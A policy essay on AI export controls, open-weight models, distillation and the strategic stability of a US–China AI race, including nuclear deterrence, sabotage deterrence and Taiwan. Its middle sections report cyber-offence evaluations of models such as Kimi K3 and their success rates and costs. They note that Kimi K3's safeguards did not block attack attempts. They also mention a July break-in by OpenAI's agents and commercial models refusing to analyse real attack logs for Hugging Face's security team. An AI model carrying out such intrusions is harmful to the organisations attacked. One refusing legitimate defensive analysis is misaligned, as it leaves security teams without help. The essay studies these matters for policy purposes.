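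The law firm Mayer Brown says Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought BIS lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government would have a stronger legal case for controlling the weights themselves, which probably do count as technology, but BIS never enforced the one rule written to control them.

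### The effect on allies

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. The French president said European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to Europe's reliance on GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

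Few countries can do the same with frontier AI because training is so expensive, but many can run a model that somebody else has published. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for steadier suppliers, including Chinese ones, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar prediction. An outage of less than three weeks is a weak reason to give up the best models, but it gives a ministry or a power company a better reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict its companies' future releases too, but it could not take back copies customers already had.

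The order may therefore have increased demand for the models that governments find hardest to control.

### Kimi K3 and the joint assessment

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, five weeks after the order, and published its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. CAISI (2026) and Britain's AISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability before the weights came out.

The first test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack in stages. It must first crash the software, then read and change memory at will, then divert the program from its normal course, and finally run code of its own choosing. The last stage, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target.

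The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Best closed American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
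| Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was far behind at building new attack tools but could sometimes break through a badly defended network. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. A patient attacker can compensate for a low success rate. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts would be

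1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%

AISI estimated that one such attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 attempts at a similar price would cost about $1,000. But ten attempts are too few to establish the true success rate, which could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. A real company might also notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker to find.

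The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the models would have been less useful to an ordinary customer. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3 may therefore have been more useful to a criminal in July 2026 than a much better model that blocked the request.

Moonshot AI followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the last phase of training. In December, AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anyone could therefore download a model that matched Mythos 5 on those tests five months after Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

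That result is more striking because Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The two findings are compatible because an attacker does not always need a new exploit to get through a network. People who have the weights can also try to restore the lost ability through further training.

Frontier models improved in the meantime. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, while OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest one it had built. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a different index and puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap between open and closed models has thus stayed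 roughly constant while both have become more dangerous. For a power company running old software, the capability of the models anyone can download matters more than the gap.

### How little hardware a released model needs

Developers often store weights in compressed form, with 4 bits for each. For Kimi K3, that comes to

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

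An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could hold the model's weights with almost no room left over. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and H200 servers normally have eight chips, so two servers are a more realistic minimum. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, though that many would suit a fast service with many users better than a small group with one task.

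A server typically costs about $400,000 in the Southeast Asian trade, so two would cost $800,000 and eight would cost $3.2 million. That is too much for most amateurs but not for a criminal gang or a small state. A group could also rent the chips without triggering the November remote-access rule, because even 64 H200s are less than a tenth of its threshold. Most users of open-weight models don't need their own chips, because hosting companies run the models and sell access. A 100-million-token attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19.

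Training a frontier model takes about 10,000 times as many chips as the minimum needed to hold Kimi K3's weights, and about 1,600 times as many as Moonshot recommends for running it. A government could therefore keep a rival state from training a frontier model without coming close to stopping a small group from running a published one.

### Distillation and the measures against it

A laboratory can distill a better model to teach its own model how to work through a hard programming problem, for example, without discovering the method itself or paying experts to write examples.

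In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. A company that checks accounts one by one would probably miss such a campaign, so it has to find links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions arriving at the same time.

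Judging by these numbers, distillation also seems to have limits. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. The answers could improve a model a good deal in the final phase of training, when relatively few good examples are enough, but the laboratory would still need its own chips to train the underlying model.

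Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. A distilled model learns only from the answers it receives, and Anthropic's classifiers block most requests for exploits, so Kimi K3 may have had few exploits to learn from. If so, safeguards against misuse also keep the most dangerous skills from spreading through distillation. But Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

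Most of the public evidence on how much distillation matters comes from American companies and officials who have a stake in the answer. The best sign that it matters is that stronger American safeguards reportedly contributed to the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5. But Moonshot attributes the gains in Kimi K3.1 Pro to more computing power and better training methods.

American laboratories can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, sharing information about suspicious accounts, and showing users only a summary of a model's reasoning. But they cannot make a model useless for distillation without making it less useful to customers, because a good answer is also a good training example for another model. Outlawing unauthorised distillation, as Anthropic wants Congress to do, might deter resellers in the United States, but American courts would have little power over a Chinese laboratory.

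### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model of withheld release, which gives each actor a rate of finding a substitute, also covers actors with several routes to one. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

λ = λ(theft) + λ(distillation) + λ(rival's release)

Suppose a foreign state would succeed in obtaining an advanced American model through theft or distillation at a combined rate of 0.55 a year, while a rival releases a comparable open-weight model after five months on average, a rate of 2.4 a year. Together the rates come to 2.95 a year, so the state would wait about four months on average for a model. If American laboratories stopped all theft and distillation, the average wait would lengthen to only five months, because the state could still download the rival's model.

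If the rival relied on distillation to build its model, the calculation understates the benefit of those measures, because stopping distillation would also delay the rival model's release. Commey's baseline also assumes that amateurs have almost no route to a substitute. For hacking, that assumption no longer holds for long, because withholding an American model keeps its abilities from amateurs only until someone publishes a similar one.

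A delay of a few months is still valuable if defenders use it. Let μ be the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which an adversary finds a substitute, and τ the length of the head start. The chance that a defender finishes first is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, selected defenders complete repairs at a rate of 2.5 a year, or just under five months each on average, and sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year. With a five-month head start, roughly the time between Mythos 5 and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a defender finishes first 55 per cent of the time. An organisation that takes two years on average, as a hospital with old equipment might, finishes first only 16 per cent of the time. Giving slow organisations money and technicians may therefore protect them better than another month of secrecy.

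Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When staff at Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, they first asked commercial models to analyse the records, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey cautions that the case does not show that publishing more model weights would have prevented the attack. It does support giving identified security teams a way past such refusals before an emergency.

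Commey also calculated the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders followed by publication in 31.3 per cent, strict control in 18.3 per cent, and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8 per cent. These figures are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Strict control was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations with a wider range, but in only 7.7 per cent with a narrower one.

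Strict control, which means withholding a model permanently, is mainly a policy against amateurs and small groups. It was the best policy in 38.2 per cent of the cases with the most misuse by opportunists, but in only 2.5 per cent of those with the least. How quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes made less difference. Strict control was best in 25.3 per cent of cases when they were slowest and 12.9 per cent when they were fastest.

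### What kinds of non-proliferation remain feasible

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that U.S. export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Evidence from 2026 supports their argument in China's case. Chinese laboratories train strong models of their own, so the United States can at most delay them by securing the weights of American models, making distillation harder, and limiting their supply of chips.

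Keeping a published model from a rogue state is not feasible. North Korea can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as anyone else, but would need thousands of chips to run it on a large scale. Embargoes and chip tracking can still make those chips hard to get.

How well non-proliferation can work against terrorists and criminals depends on the weapon. A few months' delay can do lasting good in computer security, because once a company has repaired a flaw, no later model can exploit it. Biology is much harder. If a rival published its model's weights five months later, governments would not have had time to develop and distribute vaccines against every pathogen the model might help someone make. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, so the lag of open-weight models in biology may be longer or shorter. Either way, delay would not be enough, so developers would have to keep the dangerous ability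 out of published models permanently.

The most promising way to keep dangerous skills out of a published model is to remove the relevant material from its training data and test the model before release. Companies that make synthetic DNA can add a barrier that does not depend on any model. A ban on publishing models with a virologist's skills would need the Chinese government's support, since China encourages open release. Moonshot chose to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer will accept some limits voluntarily.

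Such a rule would also be unusually easy to verify. Either government could download the published weights and test them for the forbidden ability, without sending inspectors into a data centre or asking for a company's secrets. It could also try to train the ability back in to see how thoroughly the developer had removed it.

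## Whether a wider gap makes conflict more or less likely

If well-enforced chip controls put the best American models a year or two ahead of China's, supporters of the controls expect the competition to calm, because American developers could slow down without fear of losing their lead and China could gain little by racing harder. Critics expect Chinese leaders to conclude that they are about to lose their power permanently and must act while they still can. The Cairo Review warned in 2025 that the American effort to slow Chinese AI could itself trigger a conflict.

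Nobody can test these predictions directly, but political scientists have long studied what states do when a rival grows stronger. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, applied that work to AI in five papers, published together as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

### How a lead could reduce the pressure to race

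RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares the competition to a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. A large lead changes this for the leading country because, as Amodei argued, that country can pause for safety work and still be ahead.

A large American lead would also remove one possible cause of war, an American attack. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the three proponents of deterrence through sabotage, suggests that Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if Beijing were on the verge of superintelligence. If China were far behind, Washington would not have this reason to attack.

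The lead allows more caution only if it lasts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread so fast that advantages disappear within months. This objection is strongest against the governments Abiri criticises, which drop safety rules to go faster. It is weaker against chip controls, which are an attempt to make a lead last longer by holding the rival back.

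The leader also needs to know how far ahead it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow down but can see one another's newest systems only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheat build a larger lead before its rivals respond, which makes cheating more tempting. Governments have the same difficulty. Washington can test the models that Chinese laboratories release but not the ones they keep private, so a cautious president would use only part of the apparent lead for safety work.

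A leader might not use its position peacefully, either. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, judged war unlikely in all three scenarios it analysed, but found an attack more likely from a country trying to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than from one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. If that is right, a wide American lead might tempt Washington to stop China from catching up.

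### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. War destroys things that both sides want, so both could do better by making a deal. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gave the standard explanation in 1995 for why they don't, which is that the rising state cannot commit to keeping the deal once it is stronger.

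Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If they fight now, each can expect half, minus that loss, or 40. Next year one of them will be strong enough to take 90 and leave the other 10. Both would prefer sharing equally to fighting, but once one state is stronger, nobody can make it keep a promise to share. The state that will be weaker therefore fights now, because it expects 40 from fighting and 10 from waiting. This is called the commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when neither side misunderstands the other.

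Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why AI might make it even harder for states to make believable promises. States usually make a promise believable by accepting a penalty for breaking it, such as a damaged reputation. A country with overwhelming AI might not care about its reputation, and if AI had made it vastly richer, a fine that looks enormous today would be trivial. An aggressive government could accept the penalty, behave well until it was dominant, and then break its word. Intentions can also change, since the president who makes a promise may have left office by the time it matters, and power may alter what leaders want.

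They still think reassurance could work, because a rival doesn't have to be certain it is safe. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can give anyone decisive power, that the United States is about to get such AI, or that the United States would use it to destroy their state. Each doubt makes an attack less attractive. The reassurance also only has to last until China catches up or finds some other source of strength.

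### When sabotage would pay

A simple calculation shows how these doubts matter. Let *p* be the chance, as Chinese leaders see it, that American AI will cost them *L*. Sabotage costs *C* and prevents the loss with probability *s*. It is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

Suppose the loss is 100, sabotage costs 10, and it works half the time. Sabotage is then worthwhile once *p* exceeds 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 20 per cent. Multiplying a probability for each of the three doubts that Patell and Guest describe gives *p*, as in the table below. All the numbers are invented.

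| Situation | AI can give decisive power | The US gets it first and alone | The US would use it against China | Perceived chance of loss | Net value of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tighter controls | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% | −2.5 |
| After tighter controls | 50% | 80% | 70% | 28% | +4 |
| Tighter controls with verifiable restraint | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% | −2 |

In this example, denying chips raises the danger by making a lasting American lead more likely and by making American intentions look worse. In the bottom row, the United States keeps its whole lead but brings the risk back below the threshold by convincing Beijing that it would not use its power to destroy the Chinese state. A speech would not be enough to convince Beijing. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern American models, and using hardware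 to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities.

The value of sabotage also depends on when it happens. With *p* at 28 per cent, sabotage today is worth 4. If the United States is protecting its data centres and sabotage will work only a quarter of the time next year, it will then be worth −3, so a government that intends to act has to act now. But suppose the success rate falls only to 40 per cent, and Chinese leaders will know by then whether the danger is real. They could sabotage only if it is, which makes waiting worth 0.28 × (0.4 × 100 − 10), or 8.4, more than acting today. Good information and a slow decline in the chance of success can therefore prevent an attack even when the threat looks serious.

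The largest omission so far is retaliation. If sabotage has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that would mean a loss of 1,000 for China, the expected loss from sabotage rises from 10 to 30 and the threshold from 20 to 60 per cent. If the chance of war is above 4 per cent, sabotage is never worthwhile. A small risk of nuclear war can outweigh a considerable fear of falling behind, unless leaders think falling behind would be as bad as the war.

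### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

Karl Mueller, one of the RAND and Perry World House contributors, argues that the danger depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to become invincible has the same reason to attack as one who is right.

There is little sign so far that Chinese leaders think this. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to follow closely, let American companies do the expensive pioneering, and steal or copy the results. In that case, sabotaging those companies would make no sense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests a less comforting reason for calm, that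 policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

These reasons could weaken quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and Dario Amodei was already describing something like this in September 2026. Successful controls would also make following closely a less useful strategy, since a country with too few chips to use what it copies gains less from the leader's progress. Mueller advises the country in front not to exaggerate what AI will do for its power, but American leaders are doing so. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

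Belief in a decisive advantage also made Americans more willing to take risks in a discussion exercise about a race to AGI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants considered how Washington should respond if China might reach AGI first. How seriously they took measures that could help American AI but endanger stability depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Participants in an exercise bear no consequences, so this is weak evidence about a real crisis, but it supports Mueller's point. Import AI, a newsletter, concludes from RAND's research on preventive attack that teaching officials how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely.

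A state that fears losing can also release its own AI before it is safe, instead of attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions in which this happens the "Suicide Region". Under these conditions, both countries know that the technology may destroy them, but each prefers a small chance of surviving as the winner to what it regards as certain ruin as the loser. This is a serious problem for the claim that a lead improves safety. Even if the United States used its lead to be careful, the same lead might make China less careful, and an uncontrolled Chinese system would endanger both countries.

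### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The expected loss would be much smaller if China could always threaten nuclear retaliation, as Fearon argues in his contribution to the 2025 collection. North Korea's nuclear weapons make invading it too dangerous, even though its economy is tiny and the United States has thousands more warheads. Fearon expects a nuclear power without superhuman AI to be similarly able to deter a country that has it.

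To escape this, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them in flight. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, since nobody can rehearse such an operation, and the defender could add decoys cheaply. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could move missile submarines to Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon takes from a colleague. A desperate state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities ahead of time.

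Fearon concludes that fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify panic, an all-out race or a preventive attack. If Chinese leaders agreed, their estimate of the chance that AI gives decisive power might fall from the table's 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The perceived loss would then be under 6 per cent even after tighter controls, well below the threshold for sabotage. Much of the dispute over chip controls and war therefore depends on whether nuclear deterrence will survive.

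Fearon's argument is stronger against the risk of a deliberate surprise attack than against the risk of a war that grows out of a crisis. He accepts that AI could make existing nuclear forces less secure until their owners adapted, and he thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is the more likely danger. China is more exposed to this than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. Some of the remedies are also alarming. A world in which governments hide nuclear weapons in one another's cities would hardly be stable. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't help against an AI that nobody controls.

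### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) accept that a state falling behind has reason to attack, and they want to use the threat of attack to deter any state from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this balance "the default" because, in their view, AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and disrupt, so it exists whether or not governments endorse it. A rival could interfere while a data centre is still being built, or threaten something unrelated to AI. MAIM can keep the peace only if each side recognises a dangerous project in time, roughly agrees with the other on what is forbidden, and can stop the project without starting a war.

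A country may not see its rival's breakthrough coming. Satellites can count data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that they cannot detect new algorithms, model designs or training methods, which may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in two American administrations. Research is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough might happen faster than spies can understand it.

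Mistakes are likely even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Intelligence agencies would detect 80 per cent of real cases and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is genuine is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

Seven alarms in ten would be false. But the 30 per cent chance that an alarm was real would still exceed the 20 per cent at which sabotage became worthwhile in the earlier example, so a rational government would act on the alarm and would usually be wrong. If the risk of war had raised the threshold to 60 per cent, the agencies would have to cut their false-alarm rate to below 3 per cent before an alarm alone could justify sabotage.

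*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) replies that governments can improve their ability to monitor and sabotage a rival's AI projects. That is true, but AI Frontiers notes that the access a government needs to monitor a rival's laboratory also lets it steal the laboratory's work, so the rival has good reason to shut it out. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and another contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks a long period of uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. She favours moving through that period quickly, with published test results and other signs that let each side follow the other's progress. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objects in the same collection that speed makes companies cut corners on safety, and wants verified standards instead. Both would welcome more openness, which chip controls do not provide and may discourage.

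**Agreeing on a red line.** Critics have objected from the start that the proposed red lines are vague. Mueller argues that precise ones would also cause a problem, because the rival would know exactly how far it could safely go. A vague line may keep the rival further away, but it makes misunderstanding more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race while countries are developing AI but adds instability at the end, when one of them may break out. A red line close to superintelligence would therefore be hardest to enforce in that final stage, when enforcement matters most.

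**Stopping a project without a war.** Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed how exposed such buildings are, but Iran was already at war and neither host country has nuclear weapons. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM prefer cyberattacks because they are less provocative and easier to deny. But when attacks are easy to deny, a government that expects to escape blame has little reason to fear retaliation, and the victim may punish the wrong country.

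Laboratories may also learn to resist cyberattacks, which would leave governments with threats of missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls this situation dangerously unstable. Better protection discourages sabotage by making it less likely to succeed, but a rival that still believes its survival is at stake may turn to a more violent method. Mueller argues more generally that a country cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack while also leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure its rival.

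Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by requiring both sides to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence brings the temptation to strike, but this is a weak reason to turn that temptation into official policy.

The threat of sabotage seems most useful for encouraging general caution, since a government considering a secret crash programme would have to expect interference. It is poorly suited to enforcing a precise limit. Chip controls make the threat even riskier if they lead the weaker side to believe it has little time to act.

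### Taiwan

The factories that make nearly all advanced AI chips are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. Many people have hoped that these factories would protect Taiwan, because China would not want to destroy chips it needs and the United States would defend its own supply. This idea is known as the silicon shield.

The controls make Taiwan's chip factories less of a deterrent to a Chinese attack. TSMC needs an American licence to make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so China would lose less than it once would have if the factories stopped. It could even gain relative to the United States, because Nvidia would lose most of its supply, while Huawei's factories on the mainland could keep up their much smaller output for as long as they had parts and materials. A war that stopped production in Taiwan could therefore narrow the compute gap more than years of Chinese investment would.

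China probably could not capture the lead by invading Taiwan, because the island's factories depend on foreign machines, chemicals and engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate. China would also lose chips that it still uses, including the many less advanced Taiwanese ones in its phones and cars, and the new Nvidia ones that its companies rent abroad or smuggle in. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and chips are only one of its reasons for restraint. An invasion would also risk military failure, sanctions and nuclear war.

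American dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a strong reason to defend the island, which should deter Beijing, but it would also make it hard for either government to back down in a crisis. New chip factories in Arizona would reduce the damage from a war and gradually weaken Washington's reason to fight one. Selling more chips to China would restore some of its dependence on foreign suppliers, though less than one might expect, because Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved.

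A Chinese government that already wanted to take Taiwan might also move sooner if it expected AI to make American forces much stronger by 2030. Fearon thinks that if China gained the advantage instead, better AI targeting could help it disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, each side might strike the other's AI industry even if AI played no part in causing the war.

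Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Chip export controls probably add a little to that danger by removing one of China's reasons to want Taiwan's chip factories intact. How much they add depends on whether chips matter much in Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, and there is little direct evidence that they do.

### What earlier rivalries suggest

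The most worrying precedent is from the summer of 1941, when the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, most of which came from America. Japan had enough in reserve for perhaps two years, and its leaders decided to fight before it ran out. Mueller cites their decision as an example of desperation driving a state into a disastrous war. Unlike oil, chips are not used up when they run. China can also make some of its own chips, and it can deter an attack with nuclear weapons, which Japan could not.

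Denying technology to the Soviet bloc did not lead to war during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers, machine tools and other advanced goods to the bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing and responded with spies, front companies and copied designs, much as Mueller expects China to do if it is close behind. But few people in Moscow thought that a better computer would let one country rule the other, and it is this belief about AI that makes controls on it dangerous.

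Governments also considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes and decided against them. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme, though some officials wanted to. In 1963 the Kennedy administration asked whether Moscow would cooperate against China's programme, but Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb the next year. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat sounded out the Americans about an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Countries have attacked nuclear programmes in states without nuclear weapons, including Iraq, Syria and Iran. The record suggests that nuclear powers are very reluctant to attack one another, but it contains few cases, and luck may explain some of them.

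A wide gap encouraged dangerous behaviour in 1962. The United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and most historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up the difference. Rendall and colleagues draw a lesson from the American response, which was to risk nuclear war rather than accept the deployment. The two countries signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons ten years later, when their forces were roughly equal. This sequence supports the argument for parity, although the shock of the crisis also made both governments more careful.

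Twenty years after the Cuban missile crisis, the KGB was using a computer program to compare Soviet and American power, according to a declassified American review from 1990. The program used thousands of military, political and economic indicators to score Soviet power against an American score of 100. Soviet experts considered 60 an adequate margin of safety and anything below 40 dangerously inferior, because the United States might then be tempted to strike. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. Soviet agents abroad were meanwhile looking for signs of an American attack that nobody was planning. The Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads that could survive a first strike, and it did not attack. China has a much smaller arsenal, so its confidence that those weapons would survive a first strike may matter more than how many months its AI models are behind America's.
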